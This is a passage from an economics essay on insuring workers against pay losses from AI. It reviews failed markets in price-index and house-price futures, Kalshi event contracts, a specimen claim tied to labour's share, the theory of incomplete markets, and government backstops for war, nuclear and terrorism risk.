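With pay of $60,000, a return of 5% and growth of 1%, the price of a perpetual claim is $1.5 million. If news about AI changes expected growth to −1%, the price drops to $1 million. A translator who had sold a tenth of a claim would gain $50,000 at once, well before most of her loss in pay occurred. But if expected growth rose to 2%, the price would reach $2 million and she would owe $50,000 immediately, although her higher pay would take decades to come through. Few households could make that payment, so perpetual claims suit insurers and funds better than workers.

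Sellers would need less capital if policies paid only when an occupation's income fell relative to everyone else's, as the law article also suggests. Relative falls in some occupations would be offset by relative rises in others. This would work for a technology that lowered translators' incomes but not nurses'. If AI cut everyone's pay by a quarter, however, no occupation's income would fall relative to the rest, so no policy would pay.

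### What happened when exchanges tried

Nobody has established a large market in contracts tied to pay, so the nearest evidence comes from markets in indexes of consumer prices, economic statistics and house prices. In the table, open interest is the value or number of contracts still outstanding.

| Market | Opened | Trading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer-price futures, New York | 1985 | 2 contracts in 1987, none in 1988 | Failed |
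| London house-price futures | 1991 | Very little | Closed after five months |
| Options on US payroll figures and other statistics | 2002 | About $9 million per payroll auction | Remained tiny |
| Warrants on UK house prices, London | 2003 | Cover for about 100 houses in 2004 | Hardly used |
| US consumer-price futures, Chicago | 2004 | Low, then lower | Disappointed within about a year |
| US house-price futures, Chicago | 2006 | Open interest of $109 million at the peak | A handful of contracts by the pandemic |

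Consumer-price futures let people hedge inflation, which did great damage in the 1970s. According to Shiller, quoted in Till's *Case Studies on the Success or Failure of Futures Contracts* (2015), an early proposal for them dates from 1973, but regulators delayed the market until 1985, by which time the danger had faded. A similar market in São Paulo succeeded, probably because Brazilian inflation was much more variable. These cases suggest that people buy protection when they can see the danger. This is a problem for insuring against AI losses, because cover becomes expensive once the danger is visible.

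B. R. Horrigan, writing for the Philadelphia Fed in 1987, gave another explanation, which Safehaven quotes. Nobody can store the consumer price index or buy it on a market, so traders had little opportunity to profit from gaps between the futures price and the index itself. Such trading keeps other futures markets active. Futures on labour's share of income would have the same drawback. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) tried consumer-price futures again in February 2004, and dealers blamed the contract's design for its low volumes, as Ho reported in *Turning to Europe*. The exchange later dropped another plan for inflation futures after about two years of talks, partly for lack of investor interest, according to *CME said to have shelved inflation futures plan*.

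Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank started the market in economic statistics in October 2002. Their first two auctions, of options on the monthly change in US jobs, created contracts worth $19 million, according to Goldman Sachs' *Firms open new frontier in risk management* (2002). The auctions moved to the CME in 2005. Gadanecz, Moessner and Upper, in *Economic derivatives*, found that the open interest in one popular futures contract on US government bonds was on average 5,700 times the size of the payroll auctions for a month in 2006. They thought the options suited speculators better than hedgers. An investor cares how a jobs report will affect her portfolio, but the options paid only on the report itself. The options also expired within days, so they offered no protection against a lasting fall in employment. Their small size is therefore weak evidence about the demand for insurance against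 losing a livelihood.

House prices are a better test. Many families have most of their wealth in one building, and a mortgage magnifies the risk. A household that has borrowed 80% of its home's value loses half its equity when prices fall by 10%. The Cleveland Fed (2007) noted that homeowners could do little to protect themselves. Shiller spent more than fifteen years trying to create a market for this risk, as he describes in *Derivatives Markets for Home Prices* (2008). The Chicago Board of Trade telephoned potential traders in 1993 and found people willing to sell house-price futures but nobody willing to buy. Shiller replied that sellers are easy to find because they already own houses. Investors who might buy cannot judge the contract until it has a price.

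In London, traders inflated the low trading volume with fake trades, and the scandal closed the market. Spread-betting firms and a website called HedgeStreet also failed. HedgeStreet offered consumers bets of about $10 on the direction of house prices, while a CME contract was worth $50,000 to $60,000, according to Financial Advisor. Few homeowners traded either.

The CME futures, launched in May 2006, settled on indexes that Shiller had developed with the economist Karl Case. The timing was nearly ideal because American house prices were about to fall sharply. By 21 November 2007 traders had exchanged contracts worth $612 million, but open interest had shrunk from its peak to $49 million. American households owned property worth about $20 trillion, so open contracts covered about a quarter of a cent for every $1,000 of housing. Shiller was encouraged by growth between expiry dates. During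 the pandemic, however, *Toward Livelihood Insurance* found one outstanding contract on New York house prices and four on Los Angeles, out of about 86 million contracts on the exchange.

An earlier scheme in Oak Park, Illinois, insured individual homes against a fall in value. It attracted few owners and never paid out, because Chicago prices rose. Owners had to sell to collect, which gave them less reason to hold out for a good price. Shiller blames the limited success of home-equity insurance more generally on the lack of a market where insurers could hedge.

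The law article proposes a reason why useful cover might never reach the market. Buyers would have to learn why a policy is worth having when its payout doesn't depend on their own loss, and the first company to sell one would pay to teach them while its competitors copied the product. In most years buyers would also get nothing back and regret the purchase. The article therefore proposes a temporary subsidy. The house-price contracts give some reason to doubt that this would be enough, since they drew little trading even though well-known institutions promoted them during a severe housing slump.

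New contracts also compete with older ones. Till cites a study in which 64% of the financial futures launched between 1975 and 1982 were classed as failures, often because traders already had a more easily traded substitute. Futures on Canadian silver coins failed because silver futures served nearly the same purpose. Investors who want to bet on AI can already trade shares in AI companies, and may see no need for a thinly traded contract on wages, even though the shares cover workers badly. Public support can also reduce trading. In the late 1950s the US government took on the cost and risk of holding cotton for export, and trading in cotton futures shrank because merchants had less to hedge.

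### Event contracts in 2026

Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US derivatives regulator, sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. It is now far larger than any of the markets above. It handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026, including about $68 billion in parlays, or bets on several outcomes at once (Gouker, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, 2026). But sports and parlays made up about 85% of volume in the month before 20 November, while finance and economics together made up less than 1% (Chernikova, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, 2026).

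A March list of employment markets (Kalshi, 2026) shows how small this cover was. The largest market, on whether 2026 would bring more technology layoffs than 2025, had a volume of $937,174. A market on how high US unemployment would go in 2026 had $392,404, and one on March's unemployment rate had $6,408. The contracts lasted from about a week to the rest of the year.

Trading in the layoffs market then apparently grew sharply. Chepkova (2026), in *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'*, put the market's volume above $30 million on 9 April, with traders seeing an 83% chance that layoffs would exceed 2025's total of 447,000. The two volumes are hard to reconcile, because a Kalshi executive said at the time that the market was growing by 20% a week, which would only have doubled it in a month. Either trading came in a burst or the figures count different things. Volume also counts every resale, so it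 overstates how much protection people hold.

In March, a worker who wanted to receive $12,500 if unemployment passed 6% during the year would have paid about $2,900, because the contract returned 4.31 times the stake at the listed odds. Counting each dollar traded in that market as a dollar of cover, the total would have protected 31 such workers. She might also have paid too much. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Chernikova that some institutions profit from small traders who overpay for unlikely outcomes.

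Some businesses use the exchange to hedge. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, arranged trades of $25,000 to $7 million, typically $100,000 to $250,000, and described all of them as genuine hedges, though it had only about five active trading parties. Kalshi promotes the example of a property manager in a ski town who bought contracts that pay if the slopes open late (Gouker 2026, *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*). A tool called Blanket uses AI to match a small firm's worries with existing contracts (Lichtenberg 2026, *Kalshi partners with Blanket to help small businesses hedge against risk*). These risks have a date and a clear outcome within months, whereas a career that shrinks over ten years has no such date or outcome.

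*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes contracts on employment and wages by occupation, one, two and five years ahead. It suggests that AI companies and donors pay traders to post offers, since a market with few traders doesn't attract more. The main aim is to produce forecasts for students, firms and governments. A small market could do that, but insurance can cover losses only up to the amount of money available to pay claims.

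### A specimen claim on pay

Suppose an exchange listed a ten-year claim in January 2027, with each unit covering $1,000 of yearly pay. The claim would pay out for any year that met two conditions. First, labour's share, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, averaged less than 47.5%, a tenth below its mid-2026 level. Second, inflation-adjusted pay and benefits per adult aged 25 to 54 were more than 5% below their 2026 level. The second measure would include adults without jobs, so it would reflect both lower wages and fewer jobs.

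Each unit would pay out $10 for every percentage point that pay fell beyond the first 5%. If pay fell by 25%, each unit would pay out $200. A worker earning $50,000 who held 50 units would receive $10,000 a year towards an average loss of $12,500.

The table applies both conditions to an economy where workers start with 70 out of 100, so the trigger for labour's share is 63%. It also shows a simpler claim based only on labour's share.

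| Outcome | Workers' pay | Labour's share | Claim on share alone | Specimen claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises to 150 and pay falls | 52.5 | 35% | Pays | Pays |
| Output rises to 150 and pay rises too | 75 | 50% | Pays | Pays nothing |
| Pay falls and the gains go abroad as payments for imported AI | 52.5 | 64% | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Output falls to 80 and everyone loses a fifth | 56 | 70% | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

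The second condition prevents payment in a boom that leaves workers better off. It also guards against payouts caused by the long decline in labour's share, which has averaged a tenth less since 2020 than it did in the 1990s, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. A long-dated claim from the 1990s with only the first condition would have been paying out by now. If an employment rate replaced both conditions, the claim could pay out for job losses unrelated to AI. For example, a claim that paid when fewer than 75% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs would have paid in the spring of 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

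The third row shows a serious gap for countries that import their AI. Payments to foreign suppliers are subtracted from national income, so workers lose a quarter of their pay while their share of the remaining income falls only from 70% to 64%, just short of triggering a payout. A British version would have to use workers' share of income in the United States or the world, which would add basis risk. The claim does not pay out in the last row by design, because a general slump would leave sellers poorer as well.

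Neither condition depends on whether AI caused the fall. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets four tests for a workable contract: anyone can check the result, the data will continue in the same form, traders cannot manipulate the data, and enough people care. A clause about causes fails the first test. National pay easily passes the manipulation test, because total US pay and benefits are roughly $15 trillion a year and lowering them by 1% would mean cutting $150 billion. An index for a small occupation with one dominant employer would be much easier to move. Shiller similarly warned that one labour dispute could shift an index in which the union or the employer had a stake.

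Statisticians revise official statistics, and policy changes can also move them, as customs duties do with labour's share. Because the specimen contract has a sharp cut-off, a revision from 47.4% to 47.6% would cancel a year's payments to everyone. Phasing payments in as the share falls from 49% to 46% would reduce the effect of any one revision. The contract should also specify in advance which release counts and what replaces the series if the agency stops publishing it.

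Long contracts also tie up money. On an exchange that requires full collateral, the buyer of a $1 claim pays the price p and the seller deposits the remaining 1 − p. Take a five-year claim with a 5% chance of paying, and suppose money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A seller who only wants to match that return needs

(1 − p) × 1.04⁵ = 0.95

which gives a price of about 22 cents, more than four times the expected payment of 5 cents. About three-quarters of the price compensates the seller for locking up money. An exchange could avoid most of this cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting shares as collateral. Shares in AI companies seem ideal, since they should gain value in the future in which the claim pays. But chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value in two months of 2026, and a seller who had pledged them would have had to find more collateral or give up the position.

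The natural sellers are those who gain when pay falls, such as owners of AI and employers. Shiller expected firms to want a hedge against their labour costs. A company with a $100 million payroll that sold 100,000 units would owe $20 million in a year when pay had fallen by a quarter, but its own payroll might have shrunk by $25 million. Until then it would earn premiums. The hedge fails if competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers, or if it loses business to a rival that uses AI. A cautious employer might therefore sell fewer units than its payroll alone would justify.

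Buyers may be even scarcer. Knowledge at Wharton, reviewing Shiller's book, pointed out that voluntary contracts protect only people clever or prescient enough to buy them. Workers with little money to spare would suffer most from displacement and are the least likely to buy a contract that pays nothing in most years.

### Whether anyone has enough capital

If AI cut US pay and benefits by a quarter, replacing one year's loss would cost about $3.7 trillion. The specimen claim leaves holders to bear the first 5% drop in pay and benefits themselves, so it would pay about $3 trillion if it covered every worker. According to *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, the world's reinsurers had less than $1 trillion of capital at the time of the pandemic, and they need it for storms, earthquakes and everything else they insure. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a stated disaster happens,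 supply only a small part of that capital.

The law article answers that investors would supply more capital if buyers paid for it. That is plausible for a shock to restaurants. To cover a national fall in pay, however, the insurance industry would have to grow several times over and hold the extra capital for years against an event that might never happen. Accounting and tax rules discourage insurers from building such reserves.

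AI shares are a bigger source of cover. Under the assumptions of *Hedging the Singularity*, moving $100,000 from other shares into AI shares brings in about $120,000 more if the leap in AI comes, so covering one year of losses would take roughly $3.1 trillion of AI shares. Nvidia alone passed $5 trillion in market value in October 2025. If the loss is lasting, a household in that model needs about $150,000 of AI shares to replace $12,500 a year with dividends. For the whole workforce, that comes to about $45 trillion, or one and a half times the yearly output of the United States.

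The future economy could afford the payments more easily. If output rose from about $30 trillion to $45 trillion while workers lost $3.7 trillion, other people's income would rise by nearly $19 trillion a year, and fully compensating the workers would take about a fifth of that gain. But an exchange can rely only on what sellers have already deposited, and most of this income would not yet exist. Some of it would go to founders and companies that never sold a claim.

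## When a missing market justifies public insurance

Premise 5 is that a government can supply displacement cover at a cost below its benefit. In the 1980s, economists proved that some government intervention can almost always make everyone better off in an economy with missing markets. This seems to support the premise, but the interventions in the proofs are taxes on goods and changes in how people save, not insurance. The case for public insurance also depends on why the market is missing and on what a state can do that an insurer cannot.

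### What the theorems prove

Any real economy looks inefficient beside one with complete markets, so the economist Peter Diamond proposed a fairer test in 1967. Under his test, an outcome is constrained efficient if no planner could make everyone better off by changing only how people use the assets that already exist. *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations When the Asset Market Is Incomplete* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1985) showed that economies with several goods almost always fail this test, in the sense that exceptions would practically never occur if tastes and endowments were drawn at random. In those economies "the market does not make efficient use of the existing assets", because some tiny reallocation of people's holdings would make everyone better off once the prices of goods had adjusted.

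A reshuffle helps because it moves prices, which each person takes as given. Magill and Quinzii illustrate this with households that save before they know how much work they will be able to do. Suppose the average household earns 70 from work and 30 from savings. Half of households get half the average amount of work and consume 65, while the rest get one and a half times the average and consume 135. If everyone had saved 1% less, capital would be scarcer, so wages would be 0.3% lower and the return on capital 0.7% higher. The average household would lose 0.21 in wages and gain 0.21 in capital income. The unlucky households would lose only half as much in wages, so they would gain about 0.1 overall, and the lucky ones would lose the same amount. Saving slightly less has almost no direct effect on households' welfare, since they had already chosen the amount that suited them best, so the price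 changes work like a small insurance payment.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, derived a general test for taxes. A government introduces a small tax t, compensates every household for any harm, and counts the money R that it has left. Starting from no tax,

dR/dt = Π − B

Π is what firms gain when the tax changes conditions that they cannot control, such as the average skill of job applicants. B is the extra money that households need because of such changes. Ordinary price effects drop out, since a buyer's loss is a seller's gain. When insurance markets are missing, however, how prices vary across possible futures is one of these conditions, because it determines how much risk people bear. Unless Π and B happen to cancel, a small tax or subsidy leaves money over after compensating everyone. The problem remains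 in a large economy because, although each person moves prices less, the change affects more people.

The same reasoning applies to machines that lower wages. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, one extra machine shifts 0.21 from workers to the owners of existing capital. In the 70/30 economy, before any trade, households value a unit received after displacement at 0.198 and owners value it at 0.011. A tax that deterred the last machine would therefore be worth about 0.04 to households in advance and cost owners about 0.002, and any payment from households to owners between those amounts would benefit both groups. The gain shrinks with each further machine deterred, because those machines would have produced more than they cost. Paying workers the 0.21 directly would protect them equally well without deterring any machines, so the theorem gives a reason to slow AI only where direct payments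 are impractical.

### Finding the right intervention

The theorems do not show which intervention would help, and the right direction can change with the facts. Dávila, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Constrained Efficiency in the Neoclassical Growth Model with Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Shocks*, studied the savings problem when households live for a long time and bad luck leaves some with little wealth. Suppose the unlucky half in the example own only a tenth of the average capital. A 1% cut in saving then gains them about 0.02 from the higher return but costs them 0.105 in wages, so they would be better off if everyone saved more.

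Dávila and colleagues tested three standard versions of this model. When the only risk was unemployment and wealth was fairly equal, households saved slightly too much. In the version that roughly matched actual inequality, they saved far too little. In the third, the best policy raised the capital stock from 5.6 to about 10.3 while making wealth ever more unequal. The gains are measured by households' total well-being, so some individuals may lose. In the model, people who live mostly on wages, as those whom AI displaces would, benefit from more capital of the kind that makes human work valuable.

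Even a government that knew the right direction would need a lot of information. Magill and Quinzii write that directing people's portfolios would require so much detail that it would be prohibitively expensive, so later economists looked for simpler tools such as taxes on securities. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that taxes on goods can work without the government knowing which type of person each taxpayer is. The government must still know what each type is like, and in general there must be more taxable goods than types. Greenwald and Stiglitz also leave politics out of their analysis, and concede in a footnote that critics may deny they have shown a real improvement to be possible.

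In the 70/30 economy, households and owners have a single good and no assets to reallocate. The whole gain comes from a new contract, so the argument for public insurance depends on whether a government can supply that contract.

### When a new market does harm

Adding a market for a single new security can leave everyone worse off, as the economist Oliver Hart showed with an example in 1975. Elul proved in *Welfare Effects of Financial Innovation in Incomplete Markets Economies with Several Consumption Goods* (1995) that in almost every economy with several goods and enough uninsured risks, someone could design a new asset that harms everyone, or one that benefits everyone.

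A new market lets people shift income between futures in ways they could not before, which always helps. It also changes prices, and the old prices may have been protecting people by accident. David Newbery and Joseph Stiglitz described such a case in 1984. In a simplified version, two regions each grow wheat and potatoes. The potato harvest is steady, but wheat yields are 90% above normal in one region whenever they are 90% below normal in the other. Households spend half of a fixed budget on each crop. Without trade, a bad wheat harvest raises the wheat price just enough to keep farmers' income the same, so they plant wheat on half their land.

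When trade opens, the wheat price no longer moves, and a bad harvest cuts a farmer's income almost in half. With a risk aversion of 4, farmers reduce wheat to 12% of their land. They would give up about a third of their income to avoid the new risk. Households have a steady supply of wheat, but so little of it that they are about 1.5% worse off than before.

Displacement cover could have side effects of this kind. Insured households might save less, which would leave less capital for people to work with and lower their wages. However, *Welfare-improving financial innovation with a single good* (Elul 1999) showed that in economies with one good, some new asset makes everyone better off and none can make everyone worse off. In the two-state 70/30 economy, a single claim also completes the market. Hart's result is a reason to examine how a scheme would affect wages and prices, but a weaker reason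 to expect harm from cover against a loss as large as mass displacement.

### When the obstacle is hidden information

Magill and Quinzii point out that most of these models assume missing markets without explaining why they are missing. If a contract is missing because monitoring and enforcing it would cost more than it is worth, its absence is not a failure, and a government that paid the same costs would do no better.

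Economists have debated whether missing insurance markets justify tariffs. In 1985 Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman considered people who must commit to an industry before they know world prices and cannot insure against a bad choice. They found that a tariff can be worthwhile as a crude form of insurance. In a series of papers beginning in 1987, Avinash Dixit replied that such arguments assumed insurance was unavailable without explaining why. When he modelled the reasons, such as moral hazard, and gave the government no more information than private insurers had, most of the case for the tariff disappeared.

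Edward Prescott and Robert Townsend showed in 1984 that when the obstacle to insurance is moral hazard, competing insurers who can control all of a customer's dealings reach a constrained efficient outcome. A government with the same information cannot improve on that outcome for everyone. Adverse selection is harder to fit into their framework.

Greenwald and Stiglitz dispute how much insurers can control. A fire insurer does not know whether a customer drinks heavily or owns an extinguisher. A government doesn't know either, but it can tax alcohol and subsidise extinguishers. The value of a small tax equals the resulting fall in expected claims. If insurers could see everything their customers bought, such taxes would add nothing. The disagreement is therefore about facts, and for job insurance the facts support Greenwald and Stiglitz. No insurer controls the price of a nursing course,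 but a government that insured translators could subsidise it for all of them.

The government's main tool against adverse selection is compulsion. In the earlier example, 90 workers have a 1% chance of losing their job and ten have a 22% chance. Compulsory cover of $10,000 costs each of them $310. If workers value cover at 20% more than its fair price, in line with the lower of Hendren's estimates, it is worth $120 to each of the 90 and $2,640 to each of the ten. The ten workers' gains exceed the 90 workers' losses by $6,200, so the scheme passes premise 5 if running it costs less than $62 per worker.

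But 90 of the 100 workers lose $190 each. The government can't compensate them, because it can't tell them apart from the other ten. It would have to pay $190 to all 100 and raise the same sum from them. Compulsory insurance therefore benefits everyone only if it starts before people know their own risk. After that, it redistributes from safe workers to those in danger.

Hidden information is a smaller problem for insurance against the displacement of a whole occupation. The main obstacles there are correlated claims, vague triggers and timing, which a state is better equipped to handle than hidden information.

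### Private help that public cover displaces

Friends and relatives already insure one another informally, and a public scheme can weaken those arrangements. For example, suppose chance decides each year which of two neighbours earns 130 and which earns 70. If they share, both have 100. No court enforces the sharing, so the lucky one pays only because he would otherwise lose the other's help in future. If their well-being from consuming c is −1/c and they value next year's well-being at 85% of this year's, the prospect of losing that help is enough to make him pay.

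Now the state takes 20 from whoever does well and gives it to the other. A person without the neighbour's help then has 110 or 90. Losing that help is no longer much of a threat, so if the neighbours follow the same rule every year, the most equal split they can sustain is about 105 and 95. They have less protection in total than they had without the state's transfer. If the state had transferred 30, each would have had 100 without any help from the other, so in this example protection falls because the transfer is too small.

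Dirk Krueger and Fabrizio Perri, in *Public versus Private Risk Sharing* (2011), found that the effect of public insurance depends on why private insurance is incomplete. If the markets are missing, public cover adds protection. If they exist but depend on the threat of exclusion, public cover can displace more protection than it supplies. Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull had shown in 2000 that this can happen even when the state insures only against bad years that hit the whole village, which villagers cannot insure against themselves. With that cover, villagers have less to lose by dropping out of the village's own arrangements for individual misfortunes.

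Mass displacement would hit relatives and neighbours at the same time, so informal help would cover little of the loss. The greater danger is that a small public payment makes people less willing to help each other through ordinary layoffs and illnesses, while doing little about displacement.

### What a state can do that an insurer cannot

A law making insurance compulsory can also enrol everyone on the same date, including children who will work later. In a voluntary market, people put off buying cover, and those who have not yet started work cannot buy it.

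A state can also pass a tax that will apply to firms that do not yet exist. A profits tax passed in 2027 would cover a company founded in 2035, in effect replacing the insurance that its founders could not have sold in 2027. The tax may discourage some founders from starting companies, and it reaches only profits that stay within the country's jurisdiction.

Finally, a state can promise money that it does not yet have. Unlike the seller of a claim on an exchange, it deposits nothing, because it can borrow when the loss occurs and tax the higher output later. Suppose AI cuts US pay and benefits by $3.7 trillion a year and new taxes take three years to put in place. Borrowing to cover the whole loss until then would add about $11 trillion of debt. At 4% interest, that debt would cost about $440 billion a year, or 1% of output if output has risen to $45 trillion. Rapid growth could push interest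 rates much higher, but even a 10% rate would cost only about 2.5% of output. If output had fallen instead, the government would have no added output to tax, and lenders would have less reason to trust it.

### Promises that a state may not keep

A state can offer public cover because it can tax and borrow, but it can also change the terms later. Owners who owe 48.9 after displacement in the 70/30 economy may lobby the legislature to cancel the payment. Voters may instead demand more than 48.9 once displacement has made many households poor, and owners who expect that will invest less in AI beforehand. A credible scheme therefore needs to limit what the state can take as well as guarantee what it will pay. Payments that continue until a legislature votes to stop them are harder to cancel than payments that need a new vote each year.

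The second commitment problem is that a state may be unable to refuse help. *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975), by the economist James Buchanan, describes a donor who would rather help a person in need than leave him to suffer, even if that person has not tried to help himself. The person knows this, so he has less reason to try. A credible threat to withhold help would change his behaviour, but the donor would not carry it out.

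In the 70/30 economy, the prospect of a government rescue can destroy the market even if owners are willing to sell. Households value the contract as much as a steady 69.9. If they expect the government to bring anyone without enough cover back up to a minimum above about 69, they do better to keep their premium and wait for the rescue. With the minimum at about 69, households are no better off than with the contract, and owners are worse off. Owners pay about 17 after displacement and receive no premium beforehand, which they value as much as a steady 32.0, compared with 33.5 under the contract.

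A government that will rescue people anyway has a reason to make cover compulsory, because it can then at least collect premiums first. When people reasonably expect relief, the absence of private cover is also weak evidence of a market failure. But expected relief cannot explain the whole gap in cover, since nobody has promised to restore displaced workers to anything close to their old income.

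### Conditions for public insurance

The step from a missing market to public insurance is valid if:

1. Before the outcome is known, people value the cover at more than the expected payments plus the deadweight cost of the scheme.
2. The state can overcome whatever stops private insurers, for example by compelling membership, taxing future gainers or borrowing. Where the obstacle is hidden behaviour, it needs a tool that insurers lack.
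3. The scheme's effects on wages, prices and saving do not cancel the protection.
4. The scheme adds more protection than it displaces from families, neighbours and private insurers.
5. When payment falls due, enough people have gained, or kept their incomes, within reach of the state's taxes.
6. People believe that the state will pay what it promised and take no more than it agreed, and it collects premiums from those it would rescue anyway.

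## Public backstops for war, terrorism and nuclear accidents

No government has yet provided displacement cover, so the evidence for premise 5 has to come from other risks that private insurers refused and governments took on, including floods and earthquakes. The closest precedents are the American and British schemes for enemy attack, reactor accidents and terrorism. In each case insurers had stopped selling cover or offered far too little of it, because they had no useful record of past losses and feared that a single event could ruin them. An insurer of mass displacement would face the same problems.

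### Enemy attack in the Second World War

Ordinary American fire policies excluded enemy attack, and few insurers would sell separate cover after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Within a week a federal lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, had set up an insurance company. At first it covered property automatically and free of charge. In March 1942 Congress renamed it the War Damage Corporation, allowed it up to $1 billion of public money and required it to charge premiums. Paid policies began on 1 July.

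Private fire insurers sold the policies and would have handled the claims. The insurers took a tenth of any profit or loss, up to a fixed limit, and the corporation took the rest. Premiums depended on the type of building but not its location, so a warehouse in Kansas cost as much to insure as an identical one in San Diego. This encouraged adverse selection, since owners on the coasts had more reason to buy.

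The corporation collected more than $200 million in premiums and paid out only a small part of it, because the war hardly touched the American mainland. The surplus went to the Treasury. It doesn't show that the premiums were right, since one heavy raid on Los Angeles could have wiped it out. The scheme is better evidence that a government can move quickly. It also began selling insurance after the country had entered the war, which would normally be too late, but owners still had a risk to share because nobody knew which cities the enemy would hit. If AI starts to displace workers on a large scale, people will know much more about who is going to lose.

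### Reactor accidents

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Insurers pooled their resources and offered $60 million of liability cover for each reactor, a record sum but far less than a serious accident might cost. Manufacturers and utilities would not go ahead on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added a federal indemnity, a promise to pay the operator's liabilities, of up to $500 million, and capped the industry's total liability at $560 million. Trout points out that the government set the operator's fee for the indemnity by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Operators of identical plants paid the same fee however carefully they ran them, so the fee gave them no reason to improve safety.

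In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with the industry's own. Victims of an accident at a large reactor would now draw on three sources in turn:

1. The operator's insurance for the site, which is $500 million.
2. A levy on every reactor operator in the country, collected only after an accident. It can reach about $166 million per reactor, but no more than about $25 million in any one year. With some 95 reactors, this comes to nearly $16 billion.
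3. Congress, which has promised to do what is necessary to compensate the public but has set no money aside.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm. The site's insurers pay the first $0.5 billion, which leaves $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. At $25 million a year per reactor, the operators would take four years to pay.

The only large test so far is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers opened a claims office within days and paid evacuated families' living expenses, as well as about $92,000 in lost wages to some 600 people. Including later settlements and legal costs, the accident cost the liability insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer, so the other operators paid nothing. Under the act, operators lose some of their legal defences if regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which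 makes compensation easier to obtain. Regulators ruled that Three Mile Island did not qualify. After roughly two decades of litigation, the courts rejected the health claims of about 2,000 residents.

The cost to taxpayers appears small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap on liability was worth about $600,000 a year to each reactor, but that figure depends on accident probabilities that there is little experience to check against. Compensation after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times what the American layers could supply, so most of the money after an accident of that size would require a new decision by Congress. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065 and kept this structure.

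The levy is the most interesting part for AI because it lets an industry insure the public without holding billions of dollars in reserve. It works only if the other operators are still earning money after the accident, and in Japan every reactor was idle within about fourteen months of Fukushima. A levy on companies that profit from replacing workers would not have this weakness, since the displacement would raise their profits.

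### Terrorism in Britain

In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London and caused hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Reinsurers decided to stop covering terrorism in Britain, and insurers could not carry the risk without them. In 1993 the government and the industry set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers. A second large IRA bomb hit Bishopsgate, a few streets away, in April of that year.

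Members must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asks, and must pass the risk to the pool. The pool also limited customers' ability to insure only the buildings they considered likely targets, which reduced adverse selection. After an attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, each member first pays a fixed amount. The pool then pays from its fund, which has grown to around £7 billion, and from private reinsurance. If both run out, the Treasury lends the pool as much as it needs, and the pool repays the loan from later premiums. The pool pays the Treasury a fee for this guarantee.

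Pool Re has paid more than £600 million for over a dozen attacks, mostly in the 1990s, and has never needed the Treasury's money. Among the schemes, it is the best evidence that a government guarantee can revive a private insurance market at little public cost. Its fund could grow because the IRA's campaign ended within a few years and no later attack in Britain caused nearly as much property damage.

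Pool Re also illustrates basis risk. After terrorists killed eight people at London Bridge in June 2017, police closed nearby Borough Market for more than a week. Many traders lost income but had no property damage, and the pool covered lost income only where there was physical damage. That requirement reflected the kind of attack people remembered from the 1990s, and the mismatch came to light only when the traders tried to claim. Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that the pool could cover such losses.

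### Terrorism in the United States

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $32 billion, of which reinsurers paid around two-thirds. Reinsurers then withdrew, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism from commercial policies. The price of the remaining cover jumped. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. After the attacks it could get only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million, about 276 times as much per dollar of cover.

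Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. Insurers that sell commercial property and liability policies must offer terrorism cover as well, at a price they choose, and customers may decline it. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its share of the risk. Under the rules in force in 2026, losses pass through these steps:

1. The treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, certifies that an attack was terrorism. Insured losses must exceed $5 million.
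2. Federal payments begin only if the industry's losses for the year exceed a trigger of $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the covered lines of business in the previous year.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Once losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay more.
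6. The Treasury recovers its costs through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. This is compulsory as long as the losses that insurers bear themselves are below a threshold, which has been roughly $50 billion in recent years. Within that limit, the Treasury must collect 140% of what it recovers.

Suppose a bomb causes $20 billion of insured losses, spread equally over ten insurers that each collected $5 billion in premiums the year before. Each insurer has $2 billion of losses. It pays the first $1 billion as its deductible and $200 million of the second, and the government pays the remaining $800 million. Altogether the insurers bear $12 billion and the government $8 billion. Because $12 billion is far below the threshold, the Treasury must recover all $8 billion, and the surcharges come to $11.2 billion.

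The next table compares this attack with two larger ones. The third loss falls on the whole industry, in proportion to premiums.

| Billions of dollars | Loss of 20 | Loss of 60 | Loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums of the insurers affected | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Deductibles | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Insurers' share above the deductibles | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Federal payments | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Losses above the cap | 0 | 0 | 50 |
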